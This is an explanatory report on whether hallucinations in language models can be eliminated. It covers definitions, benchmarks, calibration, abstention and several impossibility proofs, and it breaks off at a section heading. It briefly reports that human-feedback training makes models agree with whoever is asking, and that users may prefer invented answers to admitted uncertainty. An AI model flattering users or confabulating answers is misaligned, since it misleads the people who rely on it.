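# Whether hallucinations in language models can be eliminated, or only managed by restricting how outputs are used

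## What is a hallucination, and what would it mean to eliminate it?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to answer questions, summarise documents and write software, but some of their output is hallucination, which means that it is plausible and confidently stated but false, or unsupported by the source it should have followed. This differs from the medical meaning of the word, a sensory experience with no outside stimulus. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses the term for nonfactual content in reply to a user's question, often with no sign that the content is fabricated.

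Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In November 2025, they asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots responded with "I don't know".

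People mean different things by "hallucination" and "eliminate", so whether hallucinations can be eliminated depends on the definitions used.

### How a language model produces text

The pieces that a model predicts are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of many small predictions,

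$$\hat p(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n)=\prod_i \hat p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1}),$$

where each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. Nothing in this loop looks up a fact.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the training procedure runs the model through a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that this text provides examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false.

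Later training turns this text-completer into an assistant. Developers typically use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge sample answers and the model is trained towards the kind they prefer. This makes models follow instructions and reduces false statements. It also tends to make the model agree with whoever is asking, a side effect that Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) describe for life scientists in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*.

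Fluency is not evidence of truth, because language models learn form much more easily than content. Spelling, grammar and date formats follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, whereas the birthday of a little-known person follows no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday, in day-month format and only if known. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all correctly formatted, but his birthday is in autumn. Similarly, a model can easily produce a citation with a plausible author, title, journal and year whether or not the paper exists, and it gives no reliable signal of whether the citation is real.

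Most current assistants can also search the web or run code, which helps. But a model can fetch the right page and still misread it, so Sharpton and colleagues think these tools shift errors from one step to another more than they remove them.

### Contradiction, falsehood and invention

Some hallucinations contradict a source the user supplied. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) invent a news story in which a company, TechCorp, reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion and misses analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. A model's summary says TechCorp exceeded expectations. A reader can catch this kind of error by comparing the output with the source, without knowing anything else about the subject. If the article were wrong, a faithful summary would repeat the mistake, but that would not be a hallucination. Eliminating this kind of error means getting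 models to read the source accurately.

Other hallucinations are false claims about the world. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. The model has no source document to work from, so checking its answer requires an outside record. Eliminating this kind of hallucination would require the system either to hold every fact that anyone asks for or to detect which ones it lacks.

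Another kind of hallucination is invention, where the reference or entity doesn't exist. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, tested 23 models on more than 60,000 non-existent terms and entities. Even leading models often treated them as real, especially when the question assumed they existed. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers asked 57 models about microbes with fabricated Latin names and explicitly allowed "NA" as a reply. Individual models still classified between 0.5% and 92% of the names. More knowledge of real microbes wouldn't help a model find the right classification, because none exists, so it has to abstain or reject the premise. An invented reference is unusually easy to catch with an outside check, though, because a library catalogue will usually show whether it exists.

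So the remedy depends on the kind of error, and whether an answer counts as an error sometimes depends on the definition of hallucination. Liu and colleagues imagine giving a model a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asking where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question-answering might call it correct.

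They propose to fix this by stating explicitly what an output is judged against. Let $W$ be the reference world (a document, a database, the real world) and $P$ a policy for settling conflicts between sources. For an input $x$, each claim $c$ in the output gets a value $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ of true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The Holmes reply therefore contains a hallucination if $W$ is the passage, but not if $W$ is the real world. This definition doesn't match all earlier usage. Research on summarisation has long counted any unsupported statement as a hallucination, even a true one, whereas here a claim that nobody can evaluate is unknown and doesn't count as a hallucination.

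### One name for several measurements

Tests for hallucination also differ in how they define it. *HalluLens* (2025), a widely cited benchmark, separates hallucination from factual error and judges some outputs against the model's training data. By that standard, a model that repeats a mistake from its training data is wrong but hasn't hallucinated. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) draws a similar distinction, in which factuality is checked against an outside authority and hallucination depends on whether the response matches the evidence the model should have used. Even one researcher's usage can shift. Kalai's 2026 paper describes hallucinations as confident, plausible falsehoods, while *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), student notes from a lecture Kalai gave that spring, defines a hallucination as any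 false information that a model outputs. Under the broader definition, "I'm not sure, but maybe 1987" is a hallucination if the year is wrong.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The study also surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on such papers. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. The survey was small, but the respondents were describing their own papers.

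Kim and colleagues then tried to show that the confusion has consequences. When a model got a question wrong, they asked it again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they labelled the error a "semantic illusion", meaning that the model had the knowledge but misapplied it. If every version failed and the model never expressed doubt, they called the error a "confabulation". If every version failed but the model expressed doubt at least once, they put the error in a separate category, which they don't count as hallucination.

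When the instructions only asked for an answer, 36% of the wrong responses were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding one instruction that invited "I don't know" changed these figures to 4% and 32%. Part of this change comes from the labelling rule, which moves a question from confabulation to expressed uncertainty if the model says "I don't know" even once under any tested condition. But the categories also differed in how well they could be detected and corrected. Seven detection methods based on uncertainty estimates gave their highest hallucination scores to responses that already expressed doubt, so a detector can look effective by flagging answers that don't need flagging. The same methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged and about 4% of the confabulations.

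The experiments used two fairly small models (8 and 12 billion parameters), so the exact proportions may not carry over to larger ones. The point about measurement doesn't depend on those proportions. In Liu and colleagues' example, a developer reports 40% fewer hallucinations. The drop could come from better reading, better recall, more "I don't know" answers, or a change in which errors the test counts. In an example from *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial environments, the same software agent may locate a configuration file correctly from a full directory listing, make up a path from a partial listing, and make up a different path when an old log contradicts what it can currently see. The two made-up paths are separate failures that need different fixes.

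### Abstention, coverage, error rate and calibration

An abstention is a response that declines to give a definite answer, such as "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions to which a system gives a definite answer. The error rate is the share of all questions, including those it abstains on, that the system answers wrongly. OpenAI's published figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, show how far these quantities can diverge. The coverage row and the last row are calculated from the published figures.

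| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 52% | 1% |
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Correct answers | 22% | 24% |
| Error rate | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 54% | 76% |

o4-mini gave slightly more correct answers than the other model, but almost three times as many wrong ones. The other model's error rate was lower mostly because it declined to answer more often, and when it did answer, it was still wrong more often than right. An error rate means little without the share of questions answered, because a program that responds "I don't know" to every question has an error rate of zero.

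Calibration is agreement between the probability a model assigns to its outputs and how often they are right. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster: among all the days on which the forecast was a 70% chance of rain, it should rain on about 70%. For a model, the requirement is

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{assigned probability} = t) = t \quad \text{for every } t.$$

A calibrated model can often be wrong, provided it assigns low probabilities to the answers it gets wrong. Its probabilities can also be uninformative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Calibration is useful because it provides a number on which to base the decision to abstain. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues reprints results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated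 on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

### What "eliminate" can mean

The strictest standard requires a model to answer every possible question correctly, including questions nobody will ever ask. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, treats the impossibility of meeting this standard as long established. Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that some families of yes-or-no questions in mathematics have no general method of solution, so any program that must answer yes or no to all of them will sometimes be wrong.

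If a model may abstain whenever it likes, eliminating hallucinations means that it is never wrong when it does answer. Imamura calls this soundness. A sound model says "yes" only when something is true and "no" only when it is false, and abstaining doesn't count as an error. Soundness is easy to achieve. Kalai and colleagues' preprint describes a machine made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator, which can answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8 and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI correctly concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain, but the database machine answers too few questions to replace a general assistant. Imamura proves that soundness can limit how many questions a program answers. For certain sets of mathematical questions, all with definite answers, no program can be sound and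 also answer every one.

An engineer would more likely ask for an error rate below some chosen limit $\varepsilon$, on the questions that people actually send. In symbols,

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mu}\left[h(s) \notin F_0(s)\right] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ describes how often each question $s$ comes up, $h(s)$ is the model's output and $F_0(s)$ is the set of acceptable outputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that errors on infinitely many inputs are compatible with an $\varepsilon$ as small as one likes. Suppose a model fails on every question longer than a million characters and on no others. It fails on infinitely many questions, and if only one question in a billion is that long, its error rate is one in a billion. Their result assumes enough good training data and some advance knowledge of how long inputs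 tend to be, so it doesn't show that any existing model is close. Nor can mathematics choose $\varepsilon$. A made-up expansion of an acronym costs less than a made-up load limit for an elevator, as Kalai and colleagues observe in the 2026 paper.

The last meaning is that no error reaches the person who acts on the output, even if the model still makes errors. If a model invents a reference and a catalogue lookup rejects it, the model has hallucinated but no harm has followed. This is easier to achieve for some kinds of output than for others. Sharpton and colleagues note that researchers can test code on known inputs and look up citations, while interpretive claims are hard to check independently. Even when a cited paper exists, it may not support the claim, so researchers need to check that too.

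A proof against the strictest demand leaves the other three open, because each allows something that the proof rules out: declining to answer, failing rarely, or catching the error afterwards. A system that never answers also meets all three, since it makes no errors and passes none on. Each goal is therefore worth discussing only together with coverage, the share of questions the system still answers.

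Risk-tiered use is based on the expectation that some errors will remain. It classifies uses by the harm an error could do, and sets stricter conditions on who may act on an output, and after what checks, as the possible harm grows. Sharpton and colleagues propose a small version for researchers, who would spot-check low-stakes work in their own field, systematically check anything intended for publication, and seek outside validation for whatever they lack the expertise to judge.

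## Do the impossibility proofs show that every model must hallucinate?

The best-known impossibility proof is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), which concludes that nobody can eliminate hallucination from language models, whatever the architecture, training data or prompt. Suzuki and colleagues note that journalists and an online encyclopedia have since repeated this as a fundamental limit. The mathematics holds up. It rules out a model that could learn to give the one right answer to every possible question, whatever the truth happened to be. That is the strictest of the demands in the previous section, and most of the dispute is about how much the theorem implies for the weaker ones.

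### A truth built to contradict every model on a list

Defining truth in ordinary language is hard, so Xu and colleagues work in a formal world. It consists of every finite string of text, each paired with exactly one correct output. The function $f$ that gives the correct outputs is the ground truth. They take it to be computable, which means some program produces $f(s)$ for any input $s$ in finite time. A language model $h$ is also a computable function from strings to strings, and it always produces an output. The proof uses nothing else about the model, so it covers transformers (the design behind current models) and any later design that runs on a computer.

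Training means showing the model correct pairs $(s, f(s))$, with no limit on how many. Write $h^{[i]}$ for the model after $i$ pairs. The model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if

$$\forall i\;\exists s:\quad h^{[i]}(s)\neq f(s).$$

Under this definition, a model hallucinates if at every stage of training it still gets at least one string wrong, regardless of how plausible or confident its output is. It can make any finite number of mistakes without hallucinating in this sense, provided it eventually reaches a state with no errors. But a model that never corrects its error on a single string of ten million characters does hallucinate, even if it gets everything else right.

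The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. As a small example, suppose there are three models and three questions whose answers are whole numbers.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 2 | 6 |
| Model B | 5 | **1** | 6 |
| Model C | 5 | 2 | **5** |
| Constructed truth | 5 | 2 | 6 |

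Each correct answer in the last row is the bold number in its column plus one, so model A is wrong on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3. This happens however good the models are, because the correct answers are derived from theirs.

A fourth model that answered 5, 2 and 6 would match this truth on all three questions. The construction would then need a fourth question to contradict it, and there is always another because the formal world has infinitely many strings. Xu and colleagues list the models as $h_0, h_1, \dots$, give each training stage of each model its own row, and define $f(s_i)$ as some string other than the output of row $i$ on $s_i$. No row therefore matches $f$ everywhere. The function $f$ is computable only if a program can generate the list. Xu and colleagues point out that such a list can include every model whose running time grows no faster than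 a fixed power of the input length, which covers all current ones.

A small change to the argument guarantees infinitely many wrong answers per model instead of one. The correct answer to question $i$ must now differ from the answers of all the first $i$ models. In the table, the second answer cannot be 2 or 1 and the third cannot be 6 or 5, so 3 and 7 would work. Model A is then wrong on all three questions, model B on the last two and model C on the last. In an infinite list numbered from one, model $k$ is wrong on question $k$ and every later question.

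The most general theorem applies this to a list of one model. For every computable model, there is a computable ground truth on which the model errs infinitely often, however long it trains.

Xu and colleagues also give a less abstract case, in which the truth is an ordering of items, like a ranking of films. The model has seen every comparison among the earlier items and must say which of two new items comes first. Whichever it picks, the ordering puts the other first. Both orders are consistent with everything the model has seen, so more training on earlier items can't help. But it is strange to call this error a hallucination, because the model has no evidence about the two new items, and a careful person in the same position would decline to answer.

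### Whether "I don't know" counts as an error

The formal definition counts any output other than $f(s)$ as a hallucination, including "I don't know". In the ordering example, only "yes" and "no" can be correct, so a model that answers "I don't know" has still failed to reproduce $f$.

Xu and colleagues loosen this when they discuss the practical implications. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they limit their conclusion to "useful" models, which must eventually answer some question from outside their training data. Such a model may refuse any number of questions first, but once it answers one, there is a formal world in which the answer is wrong. This claim is true but much weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it means only that the answer could have been wrong had the truth been different, not that it is wrong in the user's world.

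Later papers disagree on this point. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that models could avoid many of these "inevitable" errors by replying "I don't know", which differs from the ground truth but isn't simply a wrong answer. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) is stricter. It gives the example of a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. Any sentence the model produces contradicts the request, and the paper counts silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. A refusal does fail the task, but it contains no falsehood, so it isn't a hallucination as this report uses the word.

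### From the formal world to real questions

Xu and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable in real models because it is inevitable in the formal world, which is part of the real world. But in their theorem, the truth is chosen after the model, so the theorem shows only that each model gets some truth wrong. It does not show that every model gets the same truth wrong, which is impossible if that truth is computable, because the program that computes it makes no errors.

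An appendix to the same paper goes further. Xu and colleagues prove that if a program can list a collection of computable truths, one model can learn whichever of them is the actual truth, without any remaining error, from a finite number of examples. The idea goes back to Mark Gold's 1967 work on language learning. A learner can go down the list and adopt the first candidate that fits all the examples so far, and suitable examples will eliminate the wrong candidates that come before the right one. So the impossibility applies to a model that must be able to learn any computable truth, but not to one that only has to learn truths from a list that a program can generate.

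Suzuki and colleagues close part of this gap by constructing a single truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. This truth cannot be computable, since otherwise the program computing it would be one of the models and would get everything right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which restates the diagonal argument for all models at once, likewise notes that the argument requires a truth defined outside the collection of models. Suzuki and colleagues argue that there is no justification for assuming that the facts people ask about are computable, but nobody has shown that those facts behave like the constructed truth either.

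A better argument for applying the proofs to real use is that a user could, in principle, give a model its own complete program, fix an ordering of all strings, and ask which string comes immediately after the one the model is about to output. Another program could compute the answer, but the model can't give it, because the correct string is always the one after whatever it outputs. So a model offered as a solver of all problems can't answer some questions correctly, although it can decline them and hardly anyone asks them.

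Real models also accept inputs only up to some maximum length, so the number of possible inputs is finite, though enormous. With finitely many questions, the construction can run out of columns, as it did for the fourth model in the table. A lookup table holding all the correct answers would be a computable model with no errors. Nobody could collect and store that many answers, but that is a practical limit, unrelated to the diagonal argument.

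The theorem still applies when a model checks its own work. A model and its self-checking procedure together form one computable function, so there is some ground truth on which the combination hallucinates. The same is true of a committee of several models. Xu and colleagues make an exception for models that receive information about $f$ by some route other than training examples, such as a search engine or a database. But a calculator isn't enough, because a model with a calculator is also one computable function, and someone could construct a new ground truth on which the pair hallucinates. A system falls outside the theorem when it has access to a source that reflects the actual truth, whatever that turns out to be.

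The paper also discusses limits on running time, which seem more relevant in practice. There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$ made from the letters "a" and "b", so for large $n$ no model with a polynomial time limit can list them all. Between December 2023 and May 2024, Xu and colleagues tested five models on this task, including two versions of GPT-4. The GPT-4 models listed all 64 strings of length six, but none of the five models listed all 128 strings of length seven.

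Xu and colleagues present this failure as consistent with their theory, but the theory doesn't explain it. The complete answer is 896 characters long and takes trivial computation to produce, and the time limit only matters as $n$ grows without bound, so something else about those models caused the failure. The prompt also told the models not to respond with a script, which ruled out the obvious remedy, a short program.

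Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't account for errors on problems within a model's computational ability. The invented acronyms and wrong birthdays in the previous section are such errors, since a small table could hold all the correct answers.

### Infinitely many errors with a negligible probability

The point made by Suzuki and colleagues, that infinitely many errors can still be rare, applies directly to the diagonal construction. There, model number 100 is wrong on question 100 and on every later one. Suppose that question $i$ comes up with probability $2^{-i}$. The total probability of all those forced errors is then

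$$\sum_{i=100}^{\infty} 2^{-i} = 2^{-99} \approx 1.6\times 10^{-30}.$$

The model may make other mistakes too, but the theorem doesn't require them. It puts no lower limit on the error rate.

Suzuki and colleagues go on to prove that a training method exists that makes the error rate as small as desired, with a probability as close to one as desired, whatever the truth is. They assume nothing about grammar or meaning, and they don't need the truth to be computable. They do need certain conditions on the data:

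- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions that users will later ask.
- Every training answer is acceptable. (They remark that it would essentially be enough for the most frequent answer to each question to be acceptable.)
- There is enough data. If the developer knows a bound on how common long inputs are, a single amount of data is enough for every distribution that respects the bound. Without one, some finite amount is still enough for any given distribution, but nobody can name it in advance.

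The proof uses a deliberately crude method called a "rote memoriser". It stores every question and answer from the training data, returns the stored answer when a question is repeated, and otherwise outputs an empty string. With enough data, the store contains nearly everything that users ask, so failures become rare.

The amount of data needed can be impractically large, because in the worst case it grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are more than $4\times10^{28}$ strings of exactly 20 characters, and many ordinary questions are longer than that. A better training method would not avoid the problem. Suzuki and colleagues prove that for any training method given less than a certain, exponentially large amount of data, there is some set of correct answers and some distribution of questions for which the expected error rate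 is at least one half.

They don't conclude that working language models need that much data. Real questions resemble one another, and a model that uses the resemblance can answer a question it has never seen. But they deliberately left all such regularities out of the proof, so it can't be used to estimate how well an existing model can do.

Whether the memoriser hallucinates depends on the definition of an error. Suzuki and colleagues count its empty output as a hallucination whenever an empty string isn't an acceptable answer, but in this report's terms that output is closer to an abstention. If all the training answers are right, the memoriser never states a falsehood, though it leaves some questions unanswered when data is short.

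Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm (including how much computation it needs), and that the diagonal argument can't explain them. This seems right as a reply to Xu and colleagues, but it is less reassuring for anyone using a model today. Training text contains mistakes, and users ask about things that happened after it was collected, so real data doesn't meet the conditions. A model can also produce falsehoods for statistical reasons, even when all its training text is true (see the next section).

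Whether a tiny error rate is as good as zero is a separate question. Suzuki and colleagues compare tolerating such a rate to data compression, where engineers rely on Claude Shannon's source coding theorem and accept a negligible risk of losing information. They grant that the answer can depend on the field. Scale also matters, because an error rate of one in a million means a thousand wrong answers a day if a model is asked a billion questions in that time.

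### What a model that may abstain cannot cover

Even if the diagonal theorem loses most of its force once a model may say "I don't know", other limits may remain. Imamura's 2026 paper considers a system $F$ that replies to yes-or-no questions with "Yes", "No" or "Abstain". The system is sound if it is never wrong when it answers "Yes" or "No", and it covers a set of questions if it gives one of those two answers to every question in the set. Imamura studies how much a sound system can cover.

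Take two sets of questions with no overlap, $A$ and $B$. The correct answer is "Yes" throughout $A$ and "No" throughout $B$. Suppose that $F$ is sound and covers both sets. It may do as it likes with all other questions, as long as it isn't wrong. Now let $S_F$ be the set of questions to which $F$ replies "Yes". This set contains all of $A$ and none of $B$:

$$A \subseteq S_F \subseteq \mathbb{N}\setminus B,$$

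where the questions are numbered and $\mathbb{N}$ stands for all of them. Imamura's lemma is just this observation, that such a system separates $A$ from $B$.

If $F$ is a program that always halts, then $S_F$ is a computable set, because anyone can run $F$ on a question and see whether it replies "Yes". Logicians have long known of pairs of sets that no computable set separates, which they call computably inseparable. For such a pair, no such program can be sound and also cover both sets. Imamura shows what this known fact implies for systems that abstain, and does not claim a new theorem of computability.

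The standard example comes from formal theories of arithmetic. Let $A$ be the sentences that the theory proves and $B$ the sentences that it refutes, meaning that it proves their negations. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some sentences are in neither set, and $F$ may abstain on all of them. It only has to be right about the sentences that the theory settles, but it cannot be right about all of these, even though each has a finite proof or refutation.

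To see why, suppose that some program $F$ could do it. Gödel's methods let us write a sentence $\varphi$ that is true exactly when $F$ replies "No" to $\varphi$. The theory can prove what a halting program outputs on a given input. If $F$ replies "No", the theory can prove that it does, which proves $\varphi$, so the correct reply was "Yes". If $F$ replies "Yes" or abstains, the theory can prove that $F$ doesn't reply "No", which refutes $\varphi$, so the correct reply was "No". Either way, $F$ fails on a sentence that the theory settles. This is diagonalisation again, but now abstaining doesn't help, because the task requires a definite answer to $\varphi$.

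The result depends on $F$ always halting. Consider a program that searches through all possible proofs, replies "Yes" if it finds a proof of the sentence and "No" if it finds a refutation. If the theory is consistent, this program is never wrong about what the theory proves or refutes, and it eventually settles every sentence in both sets. On a sentence that the theory leaves open, however, it runs forever and never gets round to saying "I don't know". Adding a time limit fixes that, but the program will then give up on some sentences that do have proofs. No program can tell in every case when it is safe to stop looking. (Imamura also shows that for harder pairs of sets, even a program that is allowed to run forever can't manage both soundness and coverage.)

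Some parts of mathematics don't have this problem. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is decidable, meaning an algorithm can correctly determine whether any given sentence is provable. The same is true of the first-order theory of real closed fields, which describes the real numbers with addition and multiplication. For these theories, a sound program can answer every question that the theory settles.

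Although Presburger arithmetic is decidable, Xu and colleagues list it among the problems prone to hallucination, because any complete procedure needs time that grows at least as fast as $2^{2^{cn}}$ for some constant $c$, where $n$ is the length of the sentence. A system with a realistic time limit would have to abstain on some long sentences, but all the answers it gave could still be correct.

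The theorem doesn't show how much inseparability reduces coverage in practice. It guarantees that some settled sentences go unanswered, but these could include a large share of the questions people care about or almost none of them. Imamura is clear that it is a worst-case result and doesn't estimate how often deployed models hallucinate. The theorem doesn't apply to a finite set of facts, such as the birthdays of everyone now alive, because a finite table can separate any two finite sets.

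In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that a system that is both accurate and trusted can't match human reasoning on every task. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. For any such system, there are problems that a person can easily and provably solve but the system can't.

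As an informal example, suppose a system is asked whether the statement "The system will not answer Yes to this question" is true. Answering "Yes" makes the statement false and answering "No" makes it true, so either answer is wrong. An accurate system therefore has to abstain, which makes the statement true. A person can work this out because they are outside the system and assume it is accurate. This advantage is real but narrow, and a second program given the same assumption could reason in the same way.

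### Conflicting demands inside the model

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, takes an entirely different route, through the economics of auctions. The model's internal components each hold some knowledge and bid to influence the answer. These components might be attention heads, for example, which are the parts of a transformer that select which earlier words to use. Karpowicz wants the process to have four properties:

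- **Truthfulness:** each component does best by reporting its knowledge faithfully, whatever the others report.
- **Information conservation:** the charges and credits that components receive for their influence add up to zero. Karpowicz intends this as a safeguard against fabricated content.
- **Participation:** no component with relevant knowledge is worse off for contributing.
- **Optimality:** the answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

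The theorem is that these can't all hold when the components contest the same knowledge. A case with two components shows where the conflict comes from. By a known result in auction theory, truthfulness and optimality together fix almost everything about the payments. What remains free is one term for each component, and this term can't depend on that component's own report. For the payments to sum to zero, the free terms must satisfy

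$$h_1(\theta_2) + h_2(\theta_1) = \Omega(\theta_1,\theta_2),$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two reports and $\Omega$ is the total that the free terms have to cover. In a simplified version, $\Omega$ is the number of distinct facts reported.

| Value of $\Omega$ | Neither reports | Only the first | Only the second | Both report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components hold different facts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
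| Components hold the same fact | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For any $h_1$ and $h_2$, the left side of the equation has the same sum over "neither" and "both" as over "only the first" and "only the second". The right side also has this property when the two components hold different facts, since $0+2=1+1$. When they hold the same fact, it does not, since $0+1 \neq 1+1$, so no choice of $h_1$ and $h_2$ satisfies the equation. With more components, this obstruction arises in the simplified setting only if all of them share a fact.

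Karpowicz states openly which assumptions matter. The proof never uses participation, because the other three properties already conflict. It does require honesty to pay off whatever the other components report. If honesty only needs to pay off on average, economists have known since 1979 how to design payments that balance. The proof also requires that the possible answers be too limited to express all the relevant truth. Under the paper's valuations, adding a single answer that does express it removes the conflict.

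A failure of "conservation" may have little to do with hallucination. In the example, the conflict arises because two components encode the same true fact, which would normally be a reason to expect a correct answer. Karpowicz agrees that the theorem doesn't show that the output is false, and describes the failure as more confidence than the components supplied.

A second theorem, about transformers, raises the same doubt. Karpowicz gives the example of a tiny transformer that, given "The quick brown", correctly assigns the highest probability, 31.6%, to "fox" as the next word. The account for this prediction is out of balance by 5.563. Treating two of the components as one changes the imbalance but not the model's output. A number that depends on how an analyst divides up the model can't determine whether the model's answer is true.

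Karpowicz's opening example suggests that the theorem doesn't force a model to produce false statements. In the example, a model has information that two countries were holding talks and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but it has no information about the outcome. It could invent an agreement that cuts tariffs by 15%, or it could report the information it has and add that it doesn't know how the talks ended. Karpowicz objects that users may find the second reply irritating and prefer the invented one. That preference is a problem for developers who train models on human ratings, but the second reply is true, and nothing in the mathematics prevents a model from giving it.

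## Why do models trained on true text still state falsehoods?

Mistakes in the training text cause some hallucinations, but a model pretrained only on true statements would still produce false ones. Pretraining makes a model imitate all kinds of statements that people write, including kinds it can't get right because the text leaves out most facts about most people. Unlike the computability proofs, this argument is about ordinary facts such as birthdays and predicts how often the errors should occur.

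*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) introduces the problem with an invented sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People often write sentences like this, so a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful. But any model that predicts text can also generate it, and if the keyboard's model makes up lunch reports, nearly all of them will be false. Pretraining rewards good prediction, and a false lunch report looks just like a true one that the model hasn't seen.

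### Facts that appear only once

To quantify this, Kalai and Vempala need to know how much the training text leaves out. If the text contains $n$ statements of some kind, drawn independently from everything people write, the probability that the next such statement would be new is roughly the share of the $n$ statements that appear exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's.

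The reason takes two lines of algebra. If people write statement $i$ with probability $p_i$, it appears exactly once in $n$ draws with probability $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, and it never appears with probability $(1-p_i)^n$. So

$$\text{expected share appearing once}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1},\qquad \text{expected chance of a new one}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}.$$

The sums differ only by a factor of $1-p_i$ in each term. That factor is close to 1 for rare statements, and common statements add almost nothing to either sum.

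Suppose a text contains 1,000 birthday statements. It mentions 40 famous people 20 times each, for 800 statements, and 200 other people once each. The people mentioned once account for 200 of the 1,000 statements, or 20%, so about one in five further birthday statements would concern somebody the text never mentions. Although 83% of the 240 people in the text appear only once, the estimate is 20% because it is a share of statements, and people write about the famous ones far more often.

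### Why a calibrated model fills the gap with falsehoods

The next step uses a form of calibration adapted to models that generate text. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for any probability $z$, the statements it produces with probability $z$ each are ones that people also write with probability $z$ each, on average. This applies to whole facts, not single words. Older models that predicted each word from the two before it could be calibrated word by word, but they mostly produced gibberish, so they rarely stated a plausible falsehood.

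If 20% of what people write about birthdays concerns people missing from the training text, about 20% of a calibrated model's statements about birthdays must be claims that aren't in that text. The model has no way to distinguish the true unseen claims from the false ones, and for every correct date there are 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least 99% over the choice of training text,

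$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts that appear once. The third term is tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, and the last is tiny for a large training text. If half of all lunch reports appear only once, a calibrated model should make up about half of its lunch reports.

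Kalai and Vempala derive this bound for an idealised world in which every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the model generates text without a prompt, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The last assumption matters most, because it means that nothing in the text helps to predict what is missing. It fails if, for example, people eat the same lunch every day, since a model could learn their habits and make fewer errors. Kalai and Vempala also concede that real documents contain many connected facts, which might push the minimum hallucination rate below their bound.

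In general, nobody can prove a much higher minimum, because there is a calibrated program whose hallucination rate is at most $\widehat{MF}$. The program memorises the training facts. Most of the time it repeats one at random, and with probability $\widehat{MF}$ it outputs a random statement it has never seen. It would be a useless language model, but it shows that calibration alone doesn't force more errors than the bound requires.

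### Generating is at least as hard as checking

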